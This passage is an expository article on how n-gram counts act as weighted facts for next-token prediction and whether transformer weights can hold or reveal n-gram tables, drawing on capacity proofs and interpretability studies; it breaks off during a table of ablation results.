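# N-gram counts as weighted facts in neural language models, and how much next-token prediction they explain

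## What is an n-gram count, and how can it serve as a weighted fact?

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes and predicts, usually short words or parts of words. "At noon" is a 2-gram (or bigram), and "leaves at noon" is a 3-gram (or trigram). An n-gram's count is how many times it occurs in a corpus (a collection of text). Counts alone are enough to build a working language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token.

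The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces n-grams to Andrei Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and calculated how likely a vowel was given the previous one or two letters. Claude Shannon applied n-grams to English words in 1948. From 1956, Noam Chomsky argued that such models could never fully account for grammatical knowledge, and many linguists then ignored statistical work for decades. Speech recognition groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University revived n-grams in the 1970s. Neural networks have since overtaken them, but researchers in 2026 still attach n-gram tables to large neural models.

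### Predicting the next token

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more. Rare words are split into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so the vocabulary can cover any word. At each position in a text, the model produces a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one.

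A neural model gets there in two steps. It first computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Because of the exponential, differences between logits become ratios between probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2 higher is about 7.4 times as probable.

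To write text, a program picks one token at a time from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Two models that rank the same token first at every position write identical text under greedy decoding, even if one gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3.

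### Counting

An n-gram model ignores everything except the last n−1 tokens, which form the history, h. Write C(h) for the number of times the history occurs in the corpus and C(h, w) for the number of times the token w comes straight after it. The n-gram estimate is the ratio of the two:

P(w | h) = C(h, w) / C(h)

Take a corpus of four sentences, with the full stop as a token of its own:

- the ferry leaves at noon .
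- the ferry leaves at six .
- the train leaves at noon .
- a train stops at noon .

| History | C(h) | What follows | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 4 | noon 3, six 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| leaves at | 3 | noon 2, six 1 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| ferry leaves at | 2 | noon 1, six 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| train leaves at | 1 | noon 1 | 1.00 |
| ferry stops at | 0 | nothing | undefined |

The last two rows show how the estimate fails when a phrase is rare or missing. "Train leaves at" occurs once, followed by "noon", so the estimate gives "noon" a probability of 1 and "six" a probability of 0. "Ferry stops at" never occurs, although all three words do and the phrase is good English, so the formula divides zero by zero.

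### Loss and perplexity

To compare models, researchers run them on text held out from the training corpus. At each position, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which equals the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss.

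Jurafsky and Martin trained three count models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word lowered perplexity to 170, and using the previous two words lowered it to 109. The corresponding losses are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats per word, so the first word of history reduced the loss by 1.73 nats and the second by only 0.44. Such comparisons are valid only between models with identical vocabularies, because smaller pieces of text are easier to predict at each step.

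A raw count table assigns zero probability to any continuation that never appeared in the training text. Such continuations are common in test text, and even one makes the average loss over the whole text infinite.

### Long histories inform, but most of them never occur

The number of possible n-grams grows so fast with n that no corpus comes close to covering them. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens, of which 29,066 are distinct. That vocabulary allows for about 844 million bigrams and 7 × 10^17 4-grams, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. Jurafsky and Martin found only six continuations of "It cannot be" in all the works, and a 4-gram model trained on Shakespeare copies lines from the plays when it generates text.

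More text helps, but the counts take more storage. According to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a full table of 5-gram counts for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* avoids the table by sorting every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the sorted list, so a program can count a phrase of any length by finding its first and last occurrences there.

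This let them measure how much longer histories improve prediction. They tested on documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and took their counts from 360 billion tokens of the same collection, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. They scored a prediction as correct if the counts gave the actual next token a probability above one half. A 5-gram model, which uses four tokens of history, was right at 29% of positions. Using the longest history with any match in the corpus raised this to 47%, and accuracy was above 75% where the match was at least 15 tokens long. Part of that last rise probably comes from the kind of text, because licences, quotations and standard notices repeat word for word and are easy to predict by any method. Matches that long are also uncommon, and at half of the positions the longest match was six tokens or fewer.

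In their results, the matched history had only one continuation in the corpus at more than half of all positions, so the estimate for that token was exactly 1, as with "train leaves at" above. The token was correct about 75% of the time, which makes it a good guess but far from certain.

### Backoff and smoothing

The usual remedy for a missing history is backoff: drop its oldest token and look again. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, built models with up to 300 billion n-grams from as many as 2 trillion tokens of text, and for this they introduced a deliberately crude version that they named stupid backoff:

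S(w | h) = C(h, w) / C(h), if w follows h somewhere in the corpus

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h′), if it does not, where h′ is h without its oldest token

When no history remains, the score is the token's share of the corpus. In the ferry corpus, the history "ferry stops at" has no entry, so the search moves to "stops at". "Noon" follows "stops at" every time, so its score is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. "Six" never follows "stops at" but follows "at" a quarter of the time, so its score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04. "Train" never follows "at" either, so the search falls back to its overall frequency of 2 in 24, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/24, or about 0.005.

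These numbers are not probabilities, so they are written S, for score. They sum over the vocabulary to 0.49 after "ferry stops at" and to 1.19 after "train leaves at", where "noon" alone scores 1 and the other tokens add their discounted scores. The discount of 0.4 is simply a value that worked well in practice. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), a patent application with the same title as the paper, also describes discounts that depend on the length of the n-gram. In one example, they range from 0.70 for the step from 5-grams to 4-grams down to 0.11 for the step from bigrams to single tokens.

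Liu and colleagues back off to a shorter history only when the history itself is missing. Their estimates add up to one, but some are zero, so the method has infinite perplexity unless it is mixed with another model.

Kneser-Ney smoothing, long the standard method, subtracts a little from every observed count and gives the freed probability to continuations that don't appear in the corpus. Its fallback probability for a word depends on how many different tokens the word has followed, rather than how often it occurs. In an example from the lecture slides *Discounting*, "Francisco" is frequent but follows almost nothing except "San", so it gets a low fallback probability. Stupid backoff approaches the quality of Kneser-Ney as the corpus grows and requires much less computation.

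### From a row of counts to weighted facts

A count table has one row per history. Jurafsky and Martin print part of such a table for 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, California. The word "want" occurs 927 times in them. Its row splits into separate records, of which these are five:

| History | Next token | Count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| want | to | 608 | 0.66 |
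| want | chinese | 6 | 0.0065 |
| want | food | 6 | 0.0065 |
| want | lunch | 5 | 0.0054 |
| want | eat | 1 | 0.0011 |

Each line is a weighted fact, made up of a history, a next token, and a number for how strongly the history predicts the token. Some of these facts concern grammar, such as "to" following "want". Others reflect what people in Berkeley liked to eat, and "chinese" has about six times the weight of "english" after "want". All of them are facts about the corpus, so a false sentence that appears often enough gives its n-grams high weights, and counts from Shakespeare are nearly useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*.

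A person can read such a record without knowing anything else about the model. They can also check it, because the count refers to particular places in particular documents, and Liu and colleagues can trace a prediction back to the documents behind it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) is a mathematical study of what happens when models learn from text that other models wrote. Riis fitted a trigram model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction because every probability and every backoff step in such a model can be inspected.

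One can edit the weights just as directly. Raising the weight of "six" after "leaves at" from 0.33 to 0.9 changes the score of "six" after that history and after longer histories that fall back on it, such as "train leaves at". All other scores stay the same. One can also replace the whole table. In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) stored a short list of the most frequent next tokens and their stupid-backoff scores for each history, and fed these into a neural model. They then swapped in tables counted from mathematical, biomedical and legal text without training the model further.

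Unlike an n-gram count, a trained parameter gets its value from many small adjustments, each meant to lower the loss and made while all the other parameters are also being adjusted. The same parameter usually affects predictions after many unrelated histories, and its effect depends on the values of the other parameters. Its value can't be traced to any one sentence in the corpus, and changing it by hand tends to have unintended effects elsewhere.

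In return, a network can generalise. The ferry corpus has no record for "ferry departs at", and a lookup needs identical tokens, so the records for "ferry leaves at" don't help. Backing off to "at" recovers some information but discards the verb. A neural model represents words that occur in similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about "leaves" partly carries over to "departs".

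### Where the records would have to fit in

Most large language models today are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe as the standard architecture. A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, and each layer adds to this vector. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Feed-forward layers process the vector at each position separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix, which has one row of trained numbers per vocabulary token, multiplies the final vector to produce one logit per token for softmax. The attention and feed-forward layers make up the backbone.

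A transformer contains no table of counts, but weighted facts might still contribute to its predictions. The network's own weights might hold them, or an engineer might add them from outside, at the input or the output. An engineer might also replace them with trained vectors and look those up by n-gram. In each case, the remaining question is how much of the prediction comes from these records and how much from the rest of the network's computation.

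It is hard to establish how much the counts contribute to a network's predictions. Riis proves that a learner trained on cross-entropy loss ends up with the next-token distribution of its corpus, or with the closest distribution its design allows. In Riis's comparisons, a smoothed trigram model and a small neural network both moved toward the same target. A network and a count table from the same text will therefore often agree, even if the network contains nothing resembling a table. A measure of the counts' contribution has to separate this agreement from the network's actual use of counts.

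## Can a transformer's weights hold an n-gram table exactly?

A network's predictions might match a count table because its weights contain that table. This is possible for a small table, and researchers have worked out by hand which weights would do it. But tables with longer histories soon become too large for any network, and training may fail to find the right weights even when the table would fit.

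### Two-token counts

The simplest case is a transformer with no attention or feed-forward layers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call a zero-layer transformer. It looks up the current token's embedding and multiplies it directly by the unembedding matrix. All its logits therefore come from one matrix product:

T = W_U W_E

W_E has one column per token (its embedding) and W_U has one row per token. The entry of T in row w and column u is the logit for token w after token u. The model uses no information from earlier positions, so it can only learn bigram statistics. It predicts best when T contains the logarithm of each bigram probability, because softmax turns log p back into p.

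This is easy if there are as many dimensions as tokens. Each token can have a one-hot embedding, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and W_U can be the table of log-probabilities. After "at" in the ferry corpus, the logits are −0.29 for "noon" and −1.39 for "six", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Zero counts are a small problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but a logit of −30 gives a probability of about 10^−13, which is close enough to zero.

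Real models have far fewer dimensions than their vocabularies have tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the bigram table has 2.5 billion entries, but at a width of 1,000, the two matrices that must produce them have only 50 million parameters each. Their product has a rank of at most 1,000, meaning that every column of T is a weighted sum of the same 1,000 columns. Adding a constant to all the logits after a given token doesn't change the softmax output, so the table of log-probabilities can have one extra rank. The matrices can therefore hold a table exactly only if its rank is at most 1,001, and an arbitrary table needs a rank of 50,000.

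This limit applies to the full set of probabilities. A model needs only two dimensions to get the most probable next token right, at least in exact arithmetic. The 50,000 unembedding vectors can be different points on a circle of radius 1, and each token's embedding can equal the unembedding vector of its most frequent successor. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is highest when they are identical, so that successor always gets the highest score. Under greedy decoding, this model would produce the same text as the full bigram table, although its probabilities would be badly wrong. With evenly spaced points, the top score exceeds the next highest by about 8 × 10^−9, which is too small a difference for ordinary 32-bit numbers, so a practical version would need more than two dimensions but far fewer than 50,000. Agreement on the top token is therefore weak evidence that a network has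 stored a table.

Larger transformers also contain this matrix product, because the running vector carries each embedding directly to the unembedding. In these models, other layers predict some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path adds those they don't predict. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

One can also write a bigram table into a single weight matrix inside the network, a construction that *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) takes from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues:

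W = Σ_u Σ_w log P(w | u) · unembedding(w) · embedding(u)ᵀ

Multiplying W by the embedding of "at" takes the dot product of that embedding with every token's embedding. If all embeddings are at right angles, only the terms for "at" are nonzero, and the result is a sum of unembedding vectors weighted by the right log-probabilities. But a 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 vectors at right angles. Random vectors are nearly at right angles, with dot products of around 0.03, positive or negative, but the errors from 50,000 tokens can add up to more than the stored signal. The construction works well only if the vocabulary is not much larger than the width.

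### One hidden unit as one record

A longer history requires something that responds to a combination of tokens, and a feed-forward layer can do this. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the running vector at one position. The matrices K and V each have one row per hidden unit, called the unit's key and its value. The layer takes the dot product of x with each key, which measures how well the input matches it. The function f, for example ReLU, replaces negative results with zero and leaves a coefficient for each unit. The layer then multiplies each value by its unit's coefficient, adds up the results, and adds the sum to the running vector. If a value points in the direction of the unembedding vector for "noon", an active unit raises the logit of "noon".

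Most versions also add a trained constant, called the bias, to each dot product to set a threshold for the unit. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the running vector has dimensions.

To build the record for "leaves at" by hand, suppose the running vector contains two one-hot blocks, one for the previous token and one for the current token. The key has a weight of 1 on "leaves" in the first block, 1 on "at" in the second, and 0 elsewhere. The bias is −1.

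| Last two tokens | Sum with bias | Coefficient after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| leaves at | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| stops at | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| train leaves | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The unit is active only if both tokens match. Its value can be a vector that adds 10.69 to the logit of "noon", 10 to the logit of "six", and nothing to the logits of the other eight tokens in the vocabulary. If all logits were zero before, softmax then gives "noon" a probability of 0.67 and "six" 0.33, because a difference of 0.69 between logits makes one token twice as probable as the other. The remaining tokens share about 0.0001. Setting the vector's entry for "six" 2.2 above its entry for "noon" would raise the probability of "six" to 0.9, without changing predictions after histories that leave the unit inactive.

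Here, unlike in backoff, a shorter history still contributes when a longer one matches. After "ferry leaves at", the layer adds the output of the unit for "leaves at" to that of any unit for the longer history. The longer history's unit therefore needs to store only a correction, in this case an extra 0.69 for "six", which makes "six" as probable as "noon". A network that reproduced a backoff table perfectly might therefore not have the table's numbers anywhere in its weights.

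Units in trained models are much less tidy than this one. In a 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues found, for example, a first-layer unit that responded most strongly to text ending in "substitutes". They also checked whether the top token of each unit's value was the actual next token in the training text that activated the unit most. It was for up to 3.5% of units in the upper layers and almost none in the lower ten, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Some units therefore resemble records, but a typical input activates hundreds of units per layer, and the prediction comes from their sum.

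### Collecting the last few tokens

The hand-built record assumes that the running vector already contains the previous token, which attention has to bring in. An attention layer has one or more heads. Each head scores every earlier position against the current one, turns the scores into weights, and returns a weighted average of vectors from those positions. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for any n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string exactly the same probability as the n-gram model does. Their main proofs assume hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score.

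In the most direct construction, a single layer has n−1 heads, and each head fetches one token of the history. The difficulty is making a head attend exactly h places back from any position in the text. Svete and Cotterell represent position t by the unit vector (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)). At position t, the head takes the dot product of this vector with the vector for j + h at each earlier position j. The result equals 1 only if j + h = t, which means j is h places back. At position 10, for example, a head that attends two places back gives position 8 a score of 1 and position 7 a score of 0.9998.

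The heads output n−1 one-hot vectors. A feed-forward layer has one unit for every possible history. Each unit is built like the one for "leaves at", but with a bias of −(n−2), so it is active only if all n−1 tokens match. Exactly one unit is active at each position, and its column in the output matrix contains the log-probabilities.

Other arrangements give the same probabilities:

| Heads | Layers | Attention | How the history comes together |
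|---|---|---|---|
| n−1 | 1 | hard | each head fetches one token |
| 1 | n−1 | hard | each layer copies from the position just before |
| 1 | 1 | hard | the head packs the history into the digits of numbers |
| n−1 | 1 | sparse | each head fetches one token |

With one head and n−1 layers, each position first copies its neighbour's token, then the token that its neighbour copied, and so on until it has the whole history. The version with one head and one layer uses few components but needs a feed-forward network of n−1 layers to unpack the digits. It also needs numbers whose length in bits grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the other versions, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, if the model uses plain position numbers and a less standard scoring function. The square roots above keep the scoring standard, but most of them can't be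 written exactly in a finite number of bits.

Hard and sparse attention can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero, but the softmax attention in most real models cannot. Softmax would turn scores of 1 and 0.9998 into almost equal weights. Multiplying all scores by a large constant would separate the weights more, but the gap between the scores of neighbouring positions shrinks to about 10^−10 by position 1,000. Svete and Cotterell leave softmax out of their proofs and conjecture that it can approximate the result for language models whose strings have a finite average length.

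They present these constructions as proof that suitable weights exist, and they do not expect trained models to use the same ones. Several different arrangements give identical predictions, so checking whether a model's heads attend to the last few positions, for instance, can't settle whether it has learned an n-gram table. The constructions are also unrealistically large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a trigram model has 2.5 billion possible histories, and storing 50,000 log-probabilities for each would require an output matrix with 1.25 × 10^14 entries.

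### How many histories fit

A more economical design would help only up to a point. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, prove a limit that holds for any model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. A probability distribution over v tokens has v − 1 free numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. Arbitrary distributions for N different contexts therefore have N(v − 1) free numbers in total. If the model has fewer parameters than that, the combinations of distributions it can produce are like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, which misses almost every point on the sheet. A model with k parameters can thus match arbitrary distributions for at most

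N = k / (v − 1)

contexts. For a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 10,000. Even the bigram table for that vocabulary has 100,000 histories, ten times too many, and trigram tables are far beyond reach.

The bound is for arbitrary tables, and some tables are much simpler than others. For common activation functions such as GELU, Madden and colleagues show that the bound also rules out approximate matches below some level of error. They don't say how large that error is, so a model might still hold more contexts than the bound allows, at an accuracy that is good enough in practice.

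They also show that one-layer transformers with softmax attention reach this limit, up to a constant factor. A layer with m hidden units can match any next-token distributions for m contexts. For almost any choice of embeddings, attention assigns a different number to every sequence of tokens. The hidden units turn the numbers for the m contexts into m linearly independent vectors, so solving a system of linear equations gives the right output weights. The proof still works if a weighted average of the token embeddings replaces attention.

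Unlike the hand-built records, this construction has no unit dedicated to a particular history. Every unit contributes to every context, so the network can reproduce all the stored distributions without containing any record that a person could read or edit. Each context is also a whole sequence from the start of a document. The construction doesn't control what the network predicts for sequences outside the list, so a model can store a table exactly and still be useless on new text.

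Training can find such solutions when the tables are small. Madden and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on sets of 100 to 1,000 short stories, with each story cut to ten tokens. The sets contained 377 to 2,637 different contexts. The number of parameters needed to get within 1% of the lowest possible loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of contexts.

### Why useful tables need less room

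Most of the v − 1 numbers in a row hardly matter for prediction, but the bound counts them all equally. In the restaurant corpus, "to" has a weight of 0.66 after "want". Storing only the ten most likely continuations takes ten token IDs and ten weights, or 20 numbers per history instead of 100,000. A billion numbers would then cover 50 million histories, not counting the space for the histories. Storing only the most likely token takes 17 bits per history.

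A network can save parameters in a similar way. At a width of 1,000, a hidden unit has 1,000 key weights and 1,000 value weights, regardless of vocabulary size. A billion parameters are enough for about 500,000 such units, which is 50 times the number of arbitrary distributions that the bound allows. But the units are less precise, because 1,000 value weights can't set 100,000 logits independently. Raising the logit for "noon" also raises the logits for tokens with similar unembedding vectors, which may help if those tokens are other times of day.

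A model can save more space by using regularities in the table. The key for "leaves at" could have a weight of 1 on "departs" and "arrives" as well as on "leaves". Only one token can be in the previous position, so at most one of these weights adds to the sum, and the unit is active after any of the three verbs followed by "at". This unit replaces three records and takes no more space than one. It also covers "departs at" even if that phrase never occurred in the corpus. This only works if the three histories have similar continuations, which they don't in an arbitrary table. A model can also store more outside the backbone, for example in a hashed n-gram table.

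### Learning a table is harder than holding one

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. *Attention with Markov* shows this with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. A single-layer transformer can represent these bigram probabilities, but in training it often gets stuck predicting each token's overall frequency. Deeper models reliably learn the bigram probabilities.

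Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested this for longer histories in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings of about 40 tokens from each, and trained transformers with 500,000 to 4 million parameters on those strings. In one group of n-gram models, the next-token distribution for each history was drawn independently. In the other, the distributions were computed from shared parameters, which consisted of a random vector of 16 numbers for each token and a matrix that turned the vectors of the last n−1 tokens into logits.

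For comparison, they used several classic count-based methods. The simplest is add-λ smoothing, which adds a small number λ to every count:

P(w | h) = (C(h, w) + λ) / (C(h) + λv)

In the ferry corpus, "train leaves at" occurs once, followed by "noon". With λ = 0.1 and a ten-token vocabulary, "noon" gets a probability of 1.1/2 = 0.55 and each of the other nine tokens gets 0.05. They also trained a neural n-gram model, a small feed-forward network that receives exactly the last n−1 tokens.

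The scores below measure how much worse each trained model predicted new strings than the n-gram model that had generated them. Each score is the average extra loss per string for 6-grams, so 0 would be perfect. The count-based scores are for the best classic method in each setting.

| Tokens in vocabulary | Distributions | Counts | Transformer | Neural n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | independent | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
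| 12 | independent | 17.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| 16 | independent | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| 8 | shared | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | shared | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 16 | shared | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Counting easily outperforms a transformer when the distributions are independent. With eight tokens there are 32,768 histories, and the roughly two million training tokens provide an average of about 60 examples of each. Counting uses these examples to estimate each history's distribution separately. Adjusting a transformer's weights for one history also changes its predictions after others, and those changes don't help when the distributions have no pattern in common.

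With eight tokens, the transformers failed to learn a table that was within the capacity bound. The table has about 229,000 free numbers, and even the smallest transformers had more than twice as many parameters. With 16 tokens, the table has nearly 16 million free numbers, too many for any of these transformers, and there are only about two training tokens per history, so counting does badly as well. The transformers made ten passes over the data, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. They did better with shorter histories. With 4-grams and 16 tokens, they scored 11.0 against 1.9 for counting, and with bigrams there was almost no difference.

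Shared parameters help the transformer enormously, but at these small sizes count-based methods still do slightly better. The transformer does better when histories are longer and vocabularies larger. For 8-grams over 64 tokens, Svete and colleagues report 9.5 for the transformer and 25.7 for the best count-based method. For 12-grams over 256 tokens, the scores are 34.0 and 89.9. A 12-gram model of this size has about 3 × 10^26 possible histories, so almost none of the histories in the test strings occur in training, and counts provide little information about them. But only about 11,000 numbers determine the whole table, and a network can learn about those numbers from every string.

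The neural n-gram model did better still, with 6.0 and 11.2 in these two settings. The positions that matter are built into it, whereas a transformer has to learn them. Transformers with sparse attention also did better than those with softmax attention, scoring 34.0 against 47.8 on the largest models, which fits the idea that it helps to give irrelevant positions no weight.

Natural language has both kinds of structure. A time of day follows "departs at" for much the same reason it follows "leaves at", but the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" has to be learned separately. A trained transformer therefore probably compresses most of the information in the counts and stores some exceptions individually. The basic statistics may take up surprisingly little room. *Bigram Subnetworks* reports that less than 0.2% of a trained model's parameters, mostly in the first feed-forward layer, can be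 enough to make bigram predictions.

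## Can n-gram records be found inside trained models?

Ordinary training produces some hidden units that resemble the hand-built record for "leaves at", but they are a small minority of the units in large models. Most of the bigram information that researchers have extracted comes from weights that also have other functions.

### Units that respond to a single word

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such units in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a unit's coefficient is exactly zero unless the input passes its threshold. This makes it easy to record which tokens activate each unit. They ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, code and other text through the models. A unit counted as a token detector if it met two conditions:

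- It is active at least 95% of the times that any of its tokens occurs, whatever text comes before.
- Those tokens, five at most, account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of one word. For example, one early unit responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a leading space. Its value raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", so the unit works like a row of a bigram table. It also lowers the logit of "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors lower the logits of their own tokens, which would serve no purpose in a count table. These units help remove the current token's embedding from the running vector.

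Each layer's detectors mostly cover tokens that earlier layers don't. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Voita and colleagues also found units that respond to particular trigrams (sequences of three tokens), using a looser limit of 50 trigrams per unit. Such a unit corresponds to a row of a 4-gram table because it affects the prediction of the fourth token. Larger models generally have more detectors, and the number of trigrams they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters.

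But token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the 66-billion-parameter model's roughly 2.4 million hidden units. In some of its layers, more than 70% of units were never active across a sample of over 20 million tokens. Some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that sample.

Voita and colleagues identified the histories that activate these units, but they did not compare the units' values with corpus counts or measure how predictions change when the units are removed. The result may also depend on the model's design. OPT's 350-million-parameter model normalises the running vector after each layer instead of before it, and its units are not specialised in this way.

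### A small subnetwork that predicts from one token

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen searched for bigram predictions without assuming that any single unit makes them. They kept a model's trained weights fixed and learned only which ones to switch off. The method multiplies each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the mask values to minimise

loss = cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model) + λ × average mask value

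The first term rewards the masked model for matching the bigram probabilities. The second penalises it for every weight it keeps, so a larger λ leaves fewer weights. During the search, an increasingly steep function pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, until each weight is either kept or removed. The search never removes the embeddings, the unembedding matrix or the normalisation parameters.

They applied this to eight GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. They scored each subnetwork by correlating its loss at each position in a text with the loss of a real bigram model. Every model contained a subnetwork with a correlation above 0.95. Performance levelled off at about 10 million parameters, regardless of the model's size. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million of 805 million parameters (0.17%) were enough for a correlation of 0.959. The first feed-forward layer holds more of these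 parameters than any other layer, and 18% are in attention layers. Text from this subnetwork contains stretches such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time", in which neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense.

A search with hundreds of millions of on-off choices might create bigram predictions instead of finding them. Chang and Bergen checked this by running it on versions of Pythia 1B with random weights:

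| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram losses |
|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.632 |
| Trained embeddings and unembeddings, nothing between | 0.628 |
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of random layers between trained embeddings and unembeddings | 0.986 |
| Subnetwork of a fully random model | 0.896 |

With trained embeddings and unembeddings, random layers work as well as trained ones. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings and unembeddings, and the search can find a way to connect them even through random layers. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that the trained layers store a bigram table. However, the subnetworks in this table had no penalty on their size and typically kept about half of the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether a random model also contains one as small as 0.17%.

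### Removing the subnetwork

Removing the subnetwork is a better test because it shows whether the full model depends on it. When Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's weights to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged, the loss rose drastically, and GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from each part of the model had almost no effect, and the text stayed fluent.

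They also ran the search with the full model's own predictions as the target, to find the weights that matter most for its overall performance. Removing this second set did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, although the second set was larger. The two sets overlap. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork is also in the second set, 15 times the share expected by chance.

The full model stops producing language without these weights, but it may not need them for bigram predictions. If they contained only a bigram table, the model should still be able to use the rest of the context without them, for example to repeat a name from the previous sentence. The weights more likely help convert each token's embedding into a form that all later layers rely on.

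Chang and Bergen's own measurements fit this. They estimated the rotation needed after each layer to align the running vector with the model's final vector. In GPT-2 large, the first layer alone reduces the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetwork reproduces this sharp turn towards the next token, but a random subnetwork of the same size doesn't. They don't claim that the full model computes a bigram prediction and then refines it. The random subnetwork matched the bigram subnetwork in the number of weights but not their magnitude, so removing the bigram subnetwork may do more damage partly because it contains larger weights.

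### Reading n-grams from the weights

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extract n-grams without running the model on any text. Because layers only add to the running vector, information can take many paths from the embedding to the logits, passing through some layers and skipping others. A path that skips every attention layer depends only on the current token. One can therefore compute its output for every token in the vocabulary:

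1. Take the token's embedding and normalise it.
2. Pass the result through one chosen feed-forward layer and normalise again.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix and apply softmax.

This gives one row of next-token probabilities per token, which is a complete bigram table for that path. Leaving out the second step gives the table for the direct path from embedding to unembedding.

For trigrams, the path goes through one attention head. The head's weights determine how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token, and which next tokens that earlier token promotes. Combining the two gives a score for each triple of tokens. One head in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, links "for" and "use" to "purposes". The earlier token can be any distance back, so these triples are not quite n-grams in the usual sense.

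Splitting a network into separate paths is exact only if all its layers are linear. Real networks have nonlinear layers, whose output for the sum of two vectors differs from the sum of their outputs for each vector. Chen and colleagues handle this with jets, polynomial approximations like those in a Taylor series, and collect everything left over in a remainder. The remainder can be large, and they describe the expansion as a way of rewriting the computation, not approximating it.

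The resulting tables contain recognisable phrases. At the end of OLMo-7B's training, the top ten bigrams include "its own", "make sure", "at least" and "more than". A numerical comparison with real text uses the 1,000 most frequent bigrams in a corpus. It multiplies the table's probability for each bigram by the corpus frequency of its first token, then adds up the results. A graph in *Uncovering Interpretable Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, a thesis chapter on the same method, shows this total rising to about 0.02 by the end of training. The table therefore gives these bigrams only about 2% of its probability, probably far below their share of English text. The chapter leaves a proper comparison with the training data to future work.

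To check whether the model uses what they had extracted, Chen and colleagues removed individual layers and heads and measured the change in the logits of the relevant tokens:

| Removed from OLMo-7B | N-gram pattern | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 9 | adds "'t" | −9.73 |
| Feed-forward layer 17 | adds "than" | −4.26 |
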